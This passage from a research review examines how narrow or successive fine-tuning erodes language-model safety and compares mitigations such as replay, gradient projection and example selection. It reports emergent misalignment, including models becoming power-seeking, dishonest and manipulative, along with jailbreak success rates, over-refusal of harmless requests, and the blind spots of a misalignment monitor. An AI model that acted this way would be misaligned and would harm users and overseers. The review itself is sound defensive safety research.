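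Nadaf therefore compared the mixture with two other references. The first was a merge of the four models that were each trained on a quarter of the budget. The second was a mixture of four harmless datasets of the same total size: secure code, good medical advice and two sets of technical questions and answers. The table also includes the average for models trained on one bad subject with the whole budget.

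| Training | Rise for misaligned answers | Rise for aligned answers | Net shift towards misaligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four bad subjects, trained jointly | 128.2 | 83.9 | 44.4 |
| Four bad subjects, merged | 115.6 | 62.1 | 53.5 |
| Four harmless datasets, trained jointly | 115.2 | 77.2 | 38.0 |
| One bad subject, average of four runs | 117.7 | 75.3 | 42.4 |

On the main measure, joint training on four bad subjects scored 12.6 nats higher than the merge (interval 9.3 to 16.0) and 13.0 nats higher than the harmless mixture (8.5 to 17.5). Nadaf concludes that the subjects interact during training and that their combined effect is greater than the sum of their separate effects.

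When the measure is the net shift towards misaligned answers, joint training falls 9.2 nats short of the merge (interval 5.4 to 12.9), and its lead over the harmless mixture shrinks to 6.3 nats (1.3 to 11.3). Nadaf reports this reversal and attributes it to the merge raising the probability of aligned answers much less than joint training did.

The merged model is a doubtful point of comparison on either measure. The merge adds four complete weight changes to one model, and merges that move the weights far can damage a model in general. Merging raised the probability of both kinds of answer less than joint training did, perhaps only because it made the model worse at writing such answers.

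The harmless mixture is a fairer reference, but comparing against it only tests whether bad data matters. Testing whether the number of subjects matters would also require models trained on one harmless dataset each, to see whether the gap between bad and harmless data is wider with four subjects than with one.

The last row of the table shows that spreading the budget over four bad subjects instead of one added 10.6 nats on the main measure but only 2.0 on the net shift. Insecure code alone (45.8) and financial advice alone (46.7) each produced a larger net shift than the mixture.

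The choice of test answers may also favour the mixture. The aligned and misaligned answers all came from three published models fine-tuned on bad medical, financial and sports advice. Training on all three subjects could teach a model to write more like those three models, which would make both kinds of answer more likely. Nadaf did not identify why the aligned answers became more likely.

Judged replies don't settle the question either. The judge model rated 26.9 percent of the four-subject model's replies as misaligned, compared with 1.0 percent for the harmless mixture, so bad content clearly mattered. Models trained on a single bad subject averaged 15.4 percent, but the difference from the four-subject model could be due to chance (p = 0.15). Financial advice alone gave 29.9 percent, and code with financial advice gave 41.0 percent, the highest rate.

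The results for pairs of subjects show no steady growth. Financial and sports advice together exceeded their merge by 6.0 nats on the main measure, while code with medical advice and code with financial advice each matched their merge almost exactly. Training on code and medical advice in separate blocks instead of mixing them also produced no clear surplus.

Even the positive result, a surplus of 12.6 nats, is only about a quarter of the 47.3 nats that Nadaf set before the run as the threshold for a large surplus. The experiment used one model and one training method, with three seeds for the four-subject mixture and one for most of the single-subject runs. A related experiment on the same model did not reproduce the original contrast between insecure code and the educational version. Insecure code led to misalignment rates of 1.8 to 5.2 percent, and the educational version to 4.5 to 8.0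 percent.

The experiment is therefore weak evidence of superadditivity. It is stronger evidence that bad data remains harmful when spread thinly, since dividing it equally among four subjects did at least as much damage on average as using it all on one.

### Different lessons, the same direction

Researchers can check whether bad lessons move a model in the same direction, whether or not those lessons reinforce one another. They often use persona vectors, which are directions in a model's internal state that correspond to character traits. Chen, Arditi and colleagues proposed persona vectors in 2025 to monitor and control these traits. To find one, researchers compare the model's internal states under prompts that encourage the trait and prompts that discourage it.

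Nghiem and colleagues used a similar method to track seven traits, including honesty, harmlessness and power-seeking, at every tenth training step. They trained four models on insecure code, bad medical advice, a mixture with some harmful requests, and GSM8K mathematics problems. A single direction explained 78.6 percent of the variation in how the models changed. As models moved along it, they became less harmless, less helpful and more power-seeking.

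In Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, training on harmless mathematics shifted the model's internal states in nearly the same direction as training on bad medical advice, but less far. Damage can accelerate when updates push in the same direction, so this supports the idea that unrelated objectives can reinforce one another. The support is indirect because the shifts were in internal states rather than weights, and each run started from the original model. In Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B, harmless training followed the shared direction less closely.

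A model's internal traits can change without its answers becoming misaligned. Training Llama on safe answers about extreme sports shifted its traits 72 percent as far as training it on dangerous ones, but almost none of the resulting model's answers were misaligned. Data quality also affects the shift. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) found that, by this kind of measure, models became more dishonest, overconfident and manipulative as their training answers became more wrong.

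Nghiem and colleagues built a monitor from all seven traits. On three new datasets, it missed 1.8 percent of the dangerous checkpoints and wrongly flagged 2.0 percent of the safe ones. A single persona vector for evil missed 3.7 percent and wrongly flagged 25.5 percent. The monitor usually raised the alarm at the checkpoint where misalignment appeared, so it gave little advance warning.

It also failed on models that were already misaligned when training began, and recalibration did not make it comparably reliable. This seriously limits its use for a developer who adds objectives one after another, because every round after the first starts from a model that earlier training has changed.

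### Several harmless characters in one model

Studies that train several harmless characters into one model have mostly measured role-play quality. *SHARP* (2024) comes closest to the missing experiment because it varied the number of roles and compared models trained on all of them with models trained on just one. With ordinary fine-tuning, the single-role models scored slightly higher for faithful role-play, but with LoRA the jointly trained models did better. Neither result shows whether the models still refused harmful requests.

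However, characters can interfere with one another. *Neeko* (2024) reports that fine-tuning a single LoRA module on new characters tends to make the model worse at playing earlier ones. *HyCoRA* (2025) describes a related problem in joint training, where one shared module can blur the differences between characters and separate modules can miss what the characters have in common.

*What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) combined traits in pairs by adding persona vectors while the model ran. Two traits weakened each other only when the vectors could easily change both, while traits the model already showed without the vectors stayed stable. An established aligned trait might therefore withstand an added persona, but the experiments didn't change the model's weights, so further training could have a different effect.

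A harmless personality can spread in a deployed model. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes an optional "Nerdy" personality for ChatGPT. Training for this personality had unintentionally rewarded metaphors about goblins and other creatures. The personality accounted for only 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 percent of its mentions of goblins, so its responses averaged about 78 times as many mentions as other responses.

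The reward applied only when the model had the Nerdy prompt, but during training, mentions of goblins rose by nearly the same proportion without the prompt. Some of the model's outputs then became fine-tuning data for later models. GPT-5.5 mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4, although OpenAI never launched GPT-5.5 with the Nerdy personality.

This feedback could make a habit grow faster than linearly over successive rounds, because each model would supply more examples of it to the next. OpenAI didn't measure how much each step contributed, and talking about goblins is harmless. But the same process could spread a more serious habit if developers didn't notice it in the outputs they reused.

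### How long a trained character lasts

Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025), in *Open Character Training*, trained 11 characters, including a sarcastic, a poetic and a loving one, into three small open models. They trained each character into a separate copy of each model, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when one model learns several characters. For each character, the team wrote about ten first-person statements of character. They used DPO to make the model prefer a larger model's in-character answers to its own, then fine-tuned it on 12,000 reflections and conversations that the model had written in character.

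The trained characters held up better against prompts designed to break them than characters created with system prompts or steering. But this doesn't show that they would survive further fine-tuning. The three models also became more alike during training, with the average correlation between their rankings of about 150 traits rising from 0.44 to 0.87.

Evidence from other stages of training suggests that later training can substantially change a model's character. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) varied what the pretraining data said about AI and found that later training removed most of the effect on traits such as narcissism. By contrast, *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that persona vectors taken from early in pretraining could still steer the finished model. These findings are compatible if later training changes how strongly a model shows a trait but leaves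 the trait's internal direction in place.

Later training on good answers for a single subject and task can also remove a bad persona, even after the misalignment has spread widely. Askin and colleagues took models they had misaligned with one combination of subject and task and fine-tuned them on good answers from each of the 12 combinations separately. In most cases the misalignment rate fell to nearly zero, whichever task had caused it.

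Repair was less complete in a model that also processes images. In *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents*, Gulati and Raval (2026) fine-tuned Gemma 3 4B on photographs of faces paired with racist answers. They then asked it about unrelated images, three times per question. A judge scored the answers from 0 to 100 for misalignment, and they kept the worst of the three.

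The score was 1.4 before training. It rose to 39.1 with a LoRA rank of 8, 70.7 with a rank of 128 and 71.4 with a rank of 256. Allowing training to adjust more weights increased the damage, but going from rank 128 to 256 made little difference. On text-only questions, the model scored 1.2 at rank 8 and 41.2 at rank 128, so a developer who tested only text could have missed the damage at the lower rank.

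They also varied the share of harmful examples in the training data at rank 128. The score was 39.1 with 10 percent harmful data and 70.7 with fully harmful data. The first tenth therefore did more damage than the other nine tenths combined, so damage grew more slowly as the harmful share rose. But the paper prints the same score and margin of error, 39.12 ± 1.51, for 10 percent harmful data at rank 128 and for fully harmful data at rank 8. One of the two may be a copying error, so the relationship between harmful share and damage is uncertain.

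To repair the rank-128 model, Gulati and Raval fine-tuned it on about 2,000 safe examples from an unrelated subject. The score fell from 70.7 to 40.8, reversing about 43 percent of the increase. Steering the model away from the learned misalignment, even at the best setting, lowered the score only to 50.4.

Some of the remaining misalignment score may reflect lost competence. The judge gave 95 points to an answer describing a skydiving scene unrelated to the picture, whereas Askin and colleagues counted an answer as misaligned only if it was also coherent. Keeping only the worst of three answers also raised the scores; the rank-128 model averaged 55.2 when all three counted. Gulati and Raval tested only one harmful round and one repair, and they leave open whether several narrow harmful rounds would compound or interfere with each other.

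## What slows or prevents the loss, and what does it cost?

Developers can prevent most of the loss of refusals by training the model on safe behaviour again in each later round, but this often makes it refuse more harmless requests. Other methods avoid changing the weights that refusals depend on, leave out the most disruptive training examples, or emphasise an objective more when performance on it declines. Many of these methods clearly reduce the damage. There is much less evidence on whether they change how the damage grows from one objective to the next, because few experiments test models trained with these methods after every round.

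### Replaying safe answers or copying the original model

Replay mixes examples of earlier behaviour into later training. The developer can train the model on safe answers that someone has written, or train it to reproduce the probabilities that the original model gave. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado separated the two effects on their sequences of three tasks, using the loss

L = CE(task answers) + β·CE(safe answers) + α·MSE(original scores)

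CE is cross-entropy, the usual loss for imitating a given answer. MSE is mean squared error, which here compares the model's scores for every possible next token with the original model's. The task term uses 5,000 examples per task. The other two terms share 500 replay examples, consisting of 350 harmful prompts with refusals and 150 harmless prompts with helpful answers. Setting α and β to 0 or 1 gives four methods, and the table shows their results after all three tasks, averaged over three task orders.

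| Model | Training | ASR | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | None (original model) | 52.1% | 13.0% |
| Mistral 7B | Tasks only | 69.6% | 3.9% |
| Mistral 7B | + safe answers | 1.0% | 66.4% |
| Mistral 7B | + original scores | 46.7% | 18.1% |
| Mistral 7B | + both | 7.1% | 60.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | None (original model) | 5.8% | 72.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | Tasks only | 38.3% | 11.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | + safe answers | 1.2% | 77.2% |
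| Llama 3 8B | + original scores | 4.9% | 74.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | + both | 1.4% | 72.3% |

Safe answers made Mistral much safer than the original model, but it then refused two thirds of the harmless prompts. Matching the original scores kept it close to the original model, which had complied with about half of the harmful requests. For Llama, the increase in refusals from safe answers is hard to see in the table because the original model already refused most of these harmless prompts. On an easier set of harmless prompts, safe answers raised Llama's over-refusal from 4.8 to 24.9 percent, while matching left it at 4.5 percent and combining the two methods raised it to 10.5 percent.

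Matching can only keep a model as safe as the one it copies. Alssum and colleagues applied matching to a Llama 2 7B model that they had first trained on 10,000 safety examples. After mathematics training, attacks on the model succeeded 0.5 percent of the time, compared with 66.0 percent without protection.

Neither kind of replay reduced task skill much in Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's experiments. Mistral's final code score stayed between 53.2 and 54.1 under all four methods, and replay added about 10 percent to the number of training steps. Adjusting the mix of replay examples is one way to balance safety against over-refusal. When the mix had equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, Mistral trained with the combined method refused harmless prompts 11 to 15 points less often, but its attack success rate rose by 1 to 6 points.

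Replay could also change how the damage accumulates, because it keeps pulling the model back towards a fixed standard. Suppose each new task raises the log-odds of compliance by 1, and replay then removes half of the accumulated shift. After the first four tasks, the successive shifts are 0.5, 0.75, 0.88 and 0.94, compared with 1, 2, 3 and 4 without replay. With replay, the shift never exceeds 1, however many tasks are added.

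The final results are consistent with this. Across all six task orders, the combined method's final ASR was 6.2 to 8.8 percent on Mistral and 0.8 to 2.1 percent on Llama. Without replay, reordering the same tasks changed Llama's final ASR by more than 30 percentage points. But the published replay results cover only the end of each sequence, so they don't show whether the damage levelled off earlier.

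### Refusals can survive without the old refusal direction

Earlier research found a single direction in a model's internal state that separates harmful from harmless prompts, and showed that deleting it stops most refusals. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado tracked how far this direction turned during training and found that keeping it in place did not predict safety, so tracking it may not give developers an easier way to check safety.

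On Mistral, matching the original scores left the direction almost unchanged (cosine 0.976 with the original), but the attack success rate was 46.7 percent. Training with safe answers changed the direction more, to a cosine of 0.718, and gave an attack success rate of 1.0 percent. Training on the tasks alone changed it nearly as much, to a cosine of 0.737, but made the model less safe than before.

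Deleting the direction from Llama's internal state removed 71 percent of refusals after matching, but only 6 percent after training on safe answers. So after the safe-answer training, Llama's refusals must have depended mostly on something else, perhaps another direction or another layer. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado examined only one layer per model, so they can't tell which.

### Why the same share of safe data can fail

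Guo and colleagues also mixed safety examples into the training data, at 10 percent of each domain. Their composite safety score still fell from 91.4 to 64.8 over three domains. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado used almost the same share, and their models were safer after training than before.

The weighting may explain much of this. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's loss gives the safe examples in a batch the same total weight as the task examples, so one safe example can have several times the influence of one task example. In ordinary mixing, safe examples that make up a tenth of the data have roughly a tenth of the influence. The composite score also includes truthfulness and bias, and refusal examples may do little to preserve performance on either.

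Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues found a similar weakness in *Selective Generalization* when they tried to contain emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned Qwen3 8B on bad medical advice and wanted it to behave badly only on medical questions. The bad advice stood in for any skill that is useful in one setting and harmful elsewhere. To protect the model's other behaviour, they had about 300 examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers.

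Simply mixing in these examples slightly lowered the model's alignment on general questions. Giving them more weight raised alignment, but the model then learned the medical task less well. No method removed this trade-off. The two that balanced it best were DPO on pairs of aligned and misaligned answers, and a penalty on KL divergence from the original model, measured on the 300 examples.

The examples also had to resemble the behaviour they were meant to protect. In a second experiment, Azarbal and colleagues trained a small Gemma model on greatest common divisor problems in which any answer the user proposed was correct. The model became better at mathematics but also began to agree with users who were wrong, even on unrelated subjects such as medicine. Examples of the assistant correcting false claims about capital cities helped somewhat, but only examples about common divisors kept the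 model from agreeing with wrong answers about common divisors.

In a toy experiment, the researchers taught the model a rule that assigns a colour to a point and a word, then reversed the rule for words about positive emotions. Accuracy on every other category of words fell to zero. Adding examples for a single word from another category usually restored accuracy on that word and little else, while examples for five words began to restore accuracy on categories that were not in the data.

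For a chat model, a replay set made only of refusals may therefore not protect truthfulness or character. A developer who wants to keep many aligned behaviours would need to include examples of each one in every later round of training.

### Six methods on one later task

Alssum and colleagues compared six established methods for reducing forgetting, using a safety-trained Llama 2 7B and one later task at a time. Three of the methods store a small set of safety examples, equal to 5 percent of the new data:

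- **Dark experience replay** trains the model to match the scores that the safety-trained model gave on those examples.
- **A-GEM** calculates the safety gradient at each step and, if the task gradient points against it, removes the conflicting part.
- **Refresh learning** replays the examples but first makes the model partly unlearn each batch, to keep it from memorising.

The other methods don't use stored examples during the new training. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) penalises changes to sensitive weights, and learning without forgetting keeps the model's final internal states close to the old ones on the new task's data. MagMax merges the models afterwards, keeping the larger of the two changes to each weight.

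| Method | ASR after mathematics | Mathematics score | ASR after code | Code score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 66.0% | 24.8% | 46.4% | 20.7% |
| Dark experience replay | 0.5% | 22.0% | 0.5% | 18.9% |
| A-GEM | 0.9% | 22.6% | 0.4% | 20.7% |
| Refresh learning | 0.2% | 22.0% | 0.0% | 20.1% |
| Learning without forgetting | 2.7% | 20.4% | 4.3% | 18.9% |
| MagMax | 16.0% | 22.8% | 9.3% | 14.6% |
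| EWC | 44.8% | 23.8% | 8.7% | 8.5% |

The methods that use stored examples were the safest on both tasks, but they lost 2 to 3 points in mathematics and at most 2 in code. EWC did badly on both safety and task performance. Its penalty treats each weight separately, so it can't represent a direction in which many weights change together, and refusals seem to depend on such directions.

The ranking changed when the new data contained harmful examples. With 10 percent harmful data in the mathematics task, A-GEM's ASR rose to 16.6 percent. Learning without forgetting kept ASR at 2.7 percent, but this rose to 55.6 percent when the harmful share reached 20 percent. Dark experience replay's ASR stayed at 3.5 percent, but with 10 percent harmful data it refused 14.4 percent of harmless prompts, compared with 3.0 percent for learning without forgetting.

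Very few stored examples may be enough to limit the loss. In the runs with 10 percent harmful data, Alssum and colleagues cut the safety set from 250 examples to 50, and the ASR under dark experience replay rose only from 2.3 to 3.5 percent. Each run had only one later task, so these experiments measure the size of the loss but not how it grows as tasks are added.

### Removing the harmful part of each update

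SafeAnchor, the method that Guo and colleagues propose, works on the updates themselves. For each new domain it goes through five steps:

1. It takes 500 examples of safe behaviour, calculates the Fisher information F of each LoRA layer on them, and keeps the directions that account for 90 percent of the total sensitivity. On average there are about eight per layer.
2. At every training step it removes the part of the task gradient g that lies in those directions. If the columns of V are the directions, the gradient becomes g − VVᵀg. In layers where safety is less sensitive, it puts some of the removed part back, so that the model can still learn.
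3. It adds a small penalty for KL divergence from the model as it was before the current domain, measured on the safety examples.
4. After the domain, it tests the model on 200 harmful prompts. If the refusal rate has fallen more than 5 percent below its original value, it trains for 200 steps on a mixture of safety and domain data.
5. It calculates the sensitive directions again for the changed model and merges them with the old ones.

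The next table shows the safety score of Llama 2 7B chat over five domains. SafeGrad is an earlier method that removes the part of each task gradient that conflicts with safety.

| After training on | SafeAnchor | SafeGrad | 10% safety data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 91.4 | 91.4 | 91.4 |
| Medicine | 89.8 | 84.1 | 82.5 |
| Law | 87.1 | 76.2 | 73.8 |
| Programming | 85.2 | 67.4 | 64.8 |
| Finance | 83.4 | 60.5 | 57.2 |
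| Science | 81.6 | 54.3 | 50.9 |

With SafeAnchor, the score fell by 1.6, 2.7, 1.9, 1.8 and 1.8 points, a total of about a seventh of the loss without protection. The model lost roughly the same amount in each domain, and the small differences mean little because scores varied by about a point between seeds. The reduction in total loss is a much firmer result than any effect on acceleration, because it was uncertain whether the loss accelerated without protection.

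A steady loss would be expected from this design. The KL penalty compares the model with its state before training on the current domain, so the reference model for law already includes any loss from training on medicine. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado always compared their models with the original, which could allow earlier losses to be reversed.

Most of the remaining loss may be in truthfulness and bias rather than refusals. Guo and colleagues reported an original refusal rate of 91.4 percent and repaired any model that fell below 86.8 percent. Every repair over the first three domains succeeded, so the refusal rate fell by at most 4.6 points. But the composite score, an average of three parts, fell by 6.2 points, which means the parts fell by a total of 18.6. Truthfulness and bias must account for at least 14 of those points, and the test that triggers a repair measures neither. The figures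 are hard to reconcile in other ways, so this calculation is only a reason to look at the three parts separately.

Projection accounted for most of the improvement. Without any protection, the score after three domains was 43.6. Strict projection raised it to 79.6, and partly restoring the gradient raised it to 82.4. The KL penalty then added 1.3 points and the repairs another 1.5. The weaker projection was safer, which is odd because it lets more of the harmful update through. Strict projection may have forced larger changes in other directions, but the experiment doesn't test this.

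SafeAnchor's average score on the three domain tests was 61.4, compared with 62.7 for unprotected training, and the whole process took about 1.3 times as long. The safety score doesn't include over-refusal, so it wouldn't fall if the model had started refusing harmless requests.

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado tested Safe LoRA, a simpler projection that adjusts the weights after training. On Llama, it cut the average attack success rate from 38.3 to 20.3 percent, but over-refusal rose from 11.1 to 43.7 percent. On Mistral, the same setting slightly raised the attack success rate. A stricter setting, tried on one task order, lowered it from 77.5 to 50.4 percent, close to the original model's level.

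### What a fixed projection misses

Springer and colleagues argue that training bends into sensitive directions, which suggests a problem for any method that identifies those directions only once, at the start. This bending alone does not make SafeAnchor fail, because SafeAnchor projects the gradient at every step. In the earlier example with a mathematics weight x and a refusal weight s, removing the s part of every gradient holds s at zero, so the safety loss, 4s², never rises.

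Projection can increase the damage if the sensitive direction turns as the weights change. In the variant with a safety loss of 4(s − x²/2)², the safe weights lie on a curve, and ordinary training stays close to it. A projection that holds s at zero moves the weights off that curve. At x = 0.3 the safety loss is then 0.0081, about 2,000 times what it is without the projection.

SafeAnchor recalculates the directions after each domain. Guo and colleagues found that the directions turned, but slowly. The average cosine between old and new directions was 0.87 to 0.91 for each domain and 0.82 over all three. Without the recalculation, the final safety score was 80.1 instead of 85.2, so the loss was nearly twice as large.

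That result supports both the objection and the answer. The directions still stay fixed during the roughly 940 training steps of each domain, so any turn within a domain goes uncorrected until the end. One recalculation takes about 12 minutes, against about two hours of training per domain, so it would be practical to recalculate several times per domain and see whether the steady loss of two points shrinks.

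### Leaving out the most disruptive examples

The methods that have worked best so far all need examples of safe behaviour, but Bach and colleagues use only the new task's data. For each batch, they drop examples with unusually high or low loss, calculate the length of the gradient that each remaining example would produce, and train on the 20 percent whose gradient lengths are closest to the median.

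They tested this on their sequence of four datasets. The table gives averages over the four stages.

| Model | ASR, all data | ASR, random selection | ASR, moderate gradients | Task score, all data → moderate gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 36.7% | 31.1% | 10.2% | 59.1 → 60.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44.2% | 31.9% | 18.3% | 46.5 → 46.4 |
| Qwen3 4B | 16.6% | 11.8% | 6.0% | 54.2 → 58.1 |

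Selecting training examples at random helped a little, perhaps because the models trained on less data, but selecting them by gradient size helped much more. The examples this method removes look ordinary. In a sample of everyday instructions, answers averaged 11.5 tokens for the examples with the largest gradients and 54.6 for those with moderate gradients. The large-gradient examples were often classification tasks or short factual questions, whose expected answers look nothing like a chat model's usual replies. This agrees with Fraser and colleagues' finding that models lost far less safety when they trained on answers in their own style.

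Limiting the size of large gradients, instead of removing the examples that produce them, lowered Qwen2.5 7B's attack success rate only to 31.2 percent. Choosing the examples with the smallest gradients was even safer than choosing moderate ones, but lowered task scores by 0.8 to 1.9 points. The method takes 1.5 times as long as ordinary training. It also throws away the examples a customer needs to train a model that gives short answers.

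The averages don't show how the ASR grew from stage to stage, but the mathematics scores of Qwen3 4B show that selection prevented one large drop from ordinary forgetting and left a small loss at each stage. Without selection, the model lost 32.5 points after training on the medical questions and 3.7 after reading comprehension. With selection, it learned less mathematics at first, scoring 69.9 instead of 76.6 percent, but then lost only 2.5 and 5.6 points.

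Bach and colleagues also tested a KL penalty, and it hardly helped. The average ASR was 33.5 percent on Qwen2.5 7B, and on Qwen3 4B it was slightly higher than without the penalty. Azarbal and colleagues, however, found KL penalties among the best methods. The results probably differ because Azarbal and colleagues measured the divergence on examples of aligned behaviour, while Bach and colleagues' version needed no safety data. A model can stay close to its old answers on mathematics problems while its answers to harmful requests change. Learning without forgetting shows that a constraint on task data can sometimes work, but it restricted the model's whole final internal state and reduced mathematics performance the most of the six methods.

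### Raising the weight of a neglected objective

When a developer trains several objectives jointly, the old objective is still in the loss, and protection becomes a matter of how much weight it gets. Since the covariance law says that an objective improves when its reward rises and falls with the combined score, Lu and Jiang use the covariance as a warning signal. Their method, COVER, updates the weight of objective m after each training step:

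λ_m ← λ_m × exp(η·max(0, target − c_m))

Here c_m is a running average of the covariance between objective m's reward and how strongly the training step promotes or discourages each answer. The weight grows if the covariance is below the target and otherwise stays the same.

COVER raised Qwen2.5 1.5B's final accuracy on the competition mathematics problems from 35.8 to 43.5 percent. Accuracy ended 10.1 points below its peak instead of 14.9, but the brevity score dropped from 0.959 to 0.859. COVER required negligible extra computation.

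These gains required a target of 0.40, well above the usual covariance of 0.05 to 0.16. A target of 0.15 gave no benefit. With the 0.40 target, the covariance never reached the target, so the method raised the weight on accuracy at every step, until that weight made up 74 percent of the total. The method was therefore not responding to warning signs, and a developer might get the same result by planning a steady increase in advance.

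COVER mainly delayed the decline. Accuracy began to fall after about 30 steps with equal weights and after about 100 with a target of 0.40. COVER could not prevent the collapse in a summarisation task, where the summaries shrank to about four words or word fragments each and left out nearly everything. On a 7-billion-parameter model, only one of the targets reliably helped.

Lu and Jiang used only a small number of objectives, so their results don't show how protection changes as a developer adds more. But the objectives' shares of the total weight must add up to 100 percent, so no two can both have the 74 percent that accuracy received here. Giving more weight to a neglected objective therefore helps less when several decline together.

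### Many teachers for one student

Some developers now train a separate specialist for each domain, all from the same checkpoint, and then train a single student to imitate them, instead of training one model on a long sequence of domains. The student generates an answer to a prompt, the specialist for that prompt's domain computes next-token probabilities at each position in the answer, and training reduces the KL divergence between the student's probabilities and the specialist's. This is called multi-teacher on-policy distillation, where "on-policy" means that the student learns from text it generated itself.

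The student's own text matters because it contains the student's mistakes. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026), which describes a model distilled from twelve specialists, points out that a student trained on its teachers' answers gets no guidance after making an error that a teacher would not make. According to *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026), DeepSeek-V4 used more than ten teachers.

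Training specialists separately removes one source of accumulated damage, because no specialist's training changes weights that another depends on. Interference can still occur when a single student model learns from all of them. Liang, Qu and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Branch and Consolidate*, using six specialists made from a 35-billion-parameter model at the video company Kuaishou. The starting model averaged 70.1 points over the six domains, and the specialists averaged 73.7, each in its own domain. Plain multi-teacher distillation reached 71.2, or 30.0 percent of the specialists' gain, and lowered the score on tool-based business tasks from 72.9 to 69.3. The best weight-merging method recovered 42.3 percent of the gain.

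Liang and colleagues then made four changes. They started the student from the average of all the models' weights, so that it began closer to its teachers. They chose prompts that a specialist could solve and the starting model could not, and they gave each specialist equal weight regardless of how long its answers were. Finally, they used another form of replay, keeping a frozen copy of the averaged model as an extra teacher to preserve the student's existing abilities.

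With these changes, the student recovered 91.3 percent of the gain, and a short final round aimed at its weakest domains brought this to 97.0 percent. That round raised general reasoning by 2.1 points but lowered business understanding by 0.8 and domain reasoning by 0.9, so some interference remained even in ten training steps. The percentages make the differences look large because the whole gap between the starting model and its specialists was only 3.6 points.

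How far the specialists have moved seems to matter a great deal, as it did for merging. Averaging the weights alone recovered 24.1 percent of the gain for Liang and colleagues, but *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (2026) reports 67 percent for five specialists in text and images. Distillation can also undo part of a good merge. *A Fisher-Geometric View of Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation* (2026) attributes this to gradients from domains the merge has already recovered, which keep changing weights shared with other domains. The teachers' signals also differ in size between domains, so *Beyond Teacher Assignment* (2026) rescales them to keep any one domain from dominating.

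The method takes a lot of compute, because the developer has to train every specialist and then run them all as teachers. None of these comparisons varies only the number of specialists, so they don't show whether adding a twelfth teacher harms the student more than adding a sixth.

Liang and colleagues' six domains did not include refusals. A developer could treat safety as another domain, with its own teacher and prompts throughout the distillation. *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes a model built this way, whose specialist domains include safety alignment, search, coding and mathematics.
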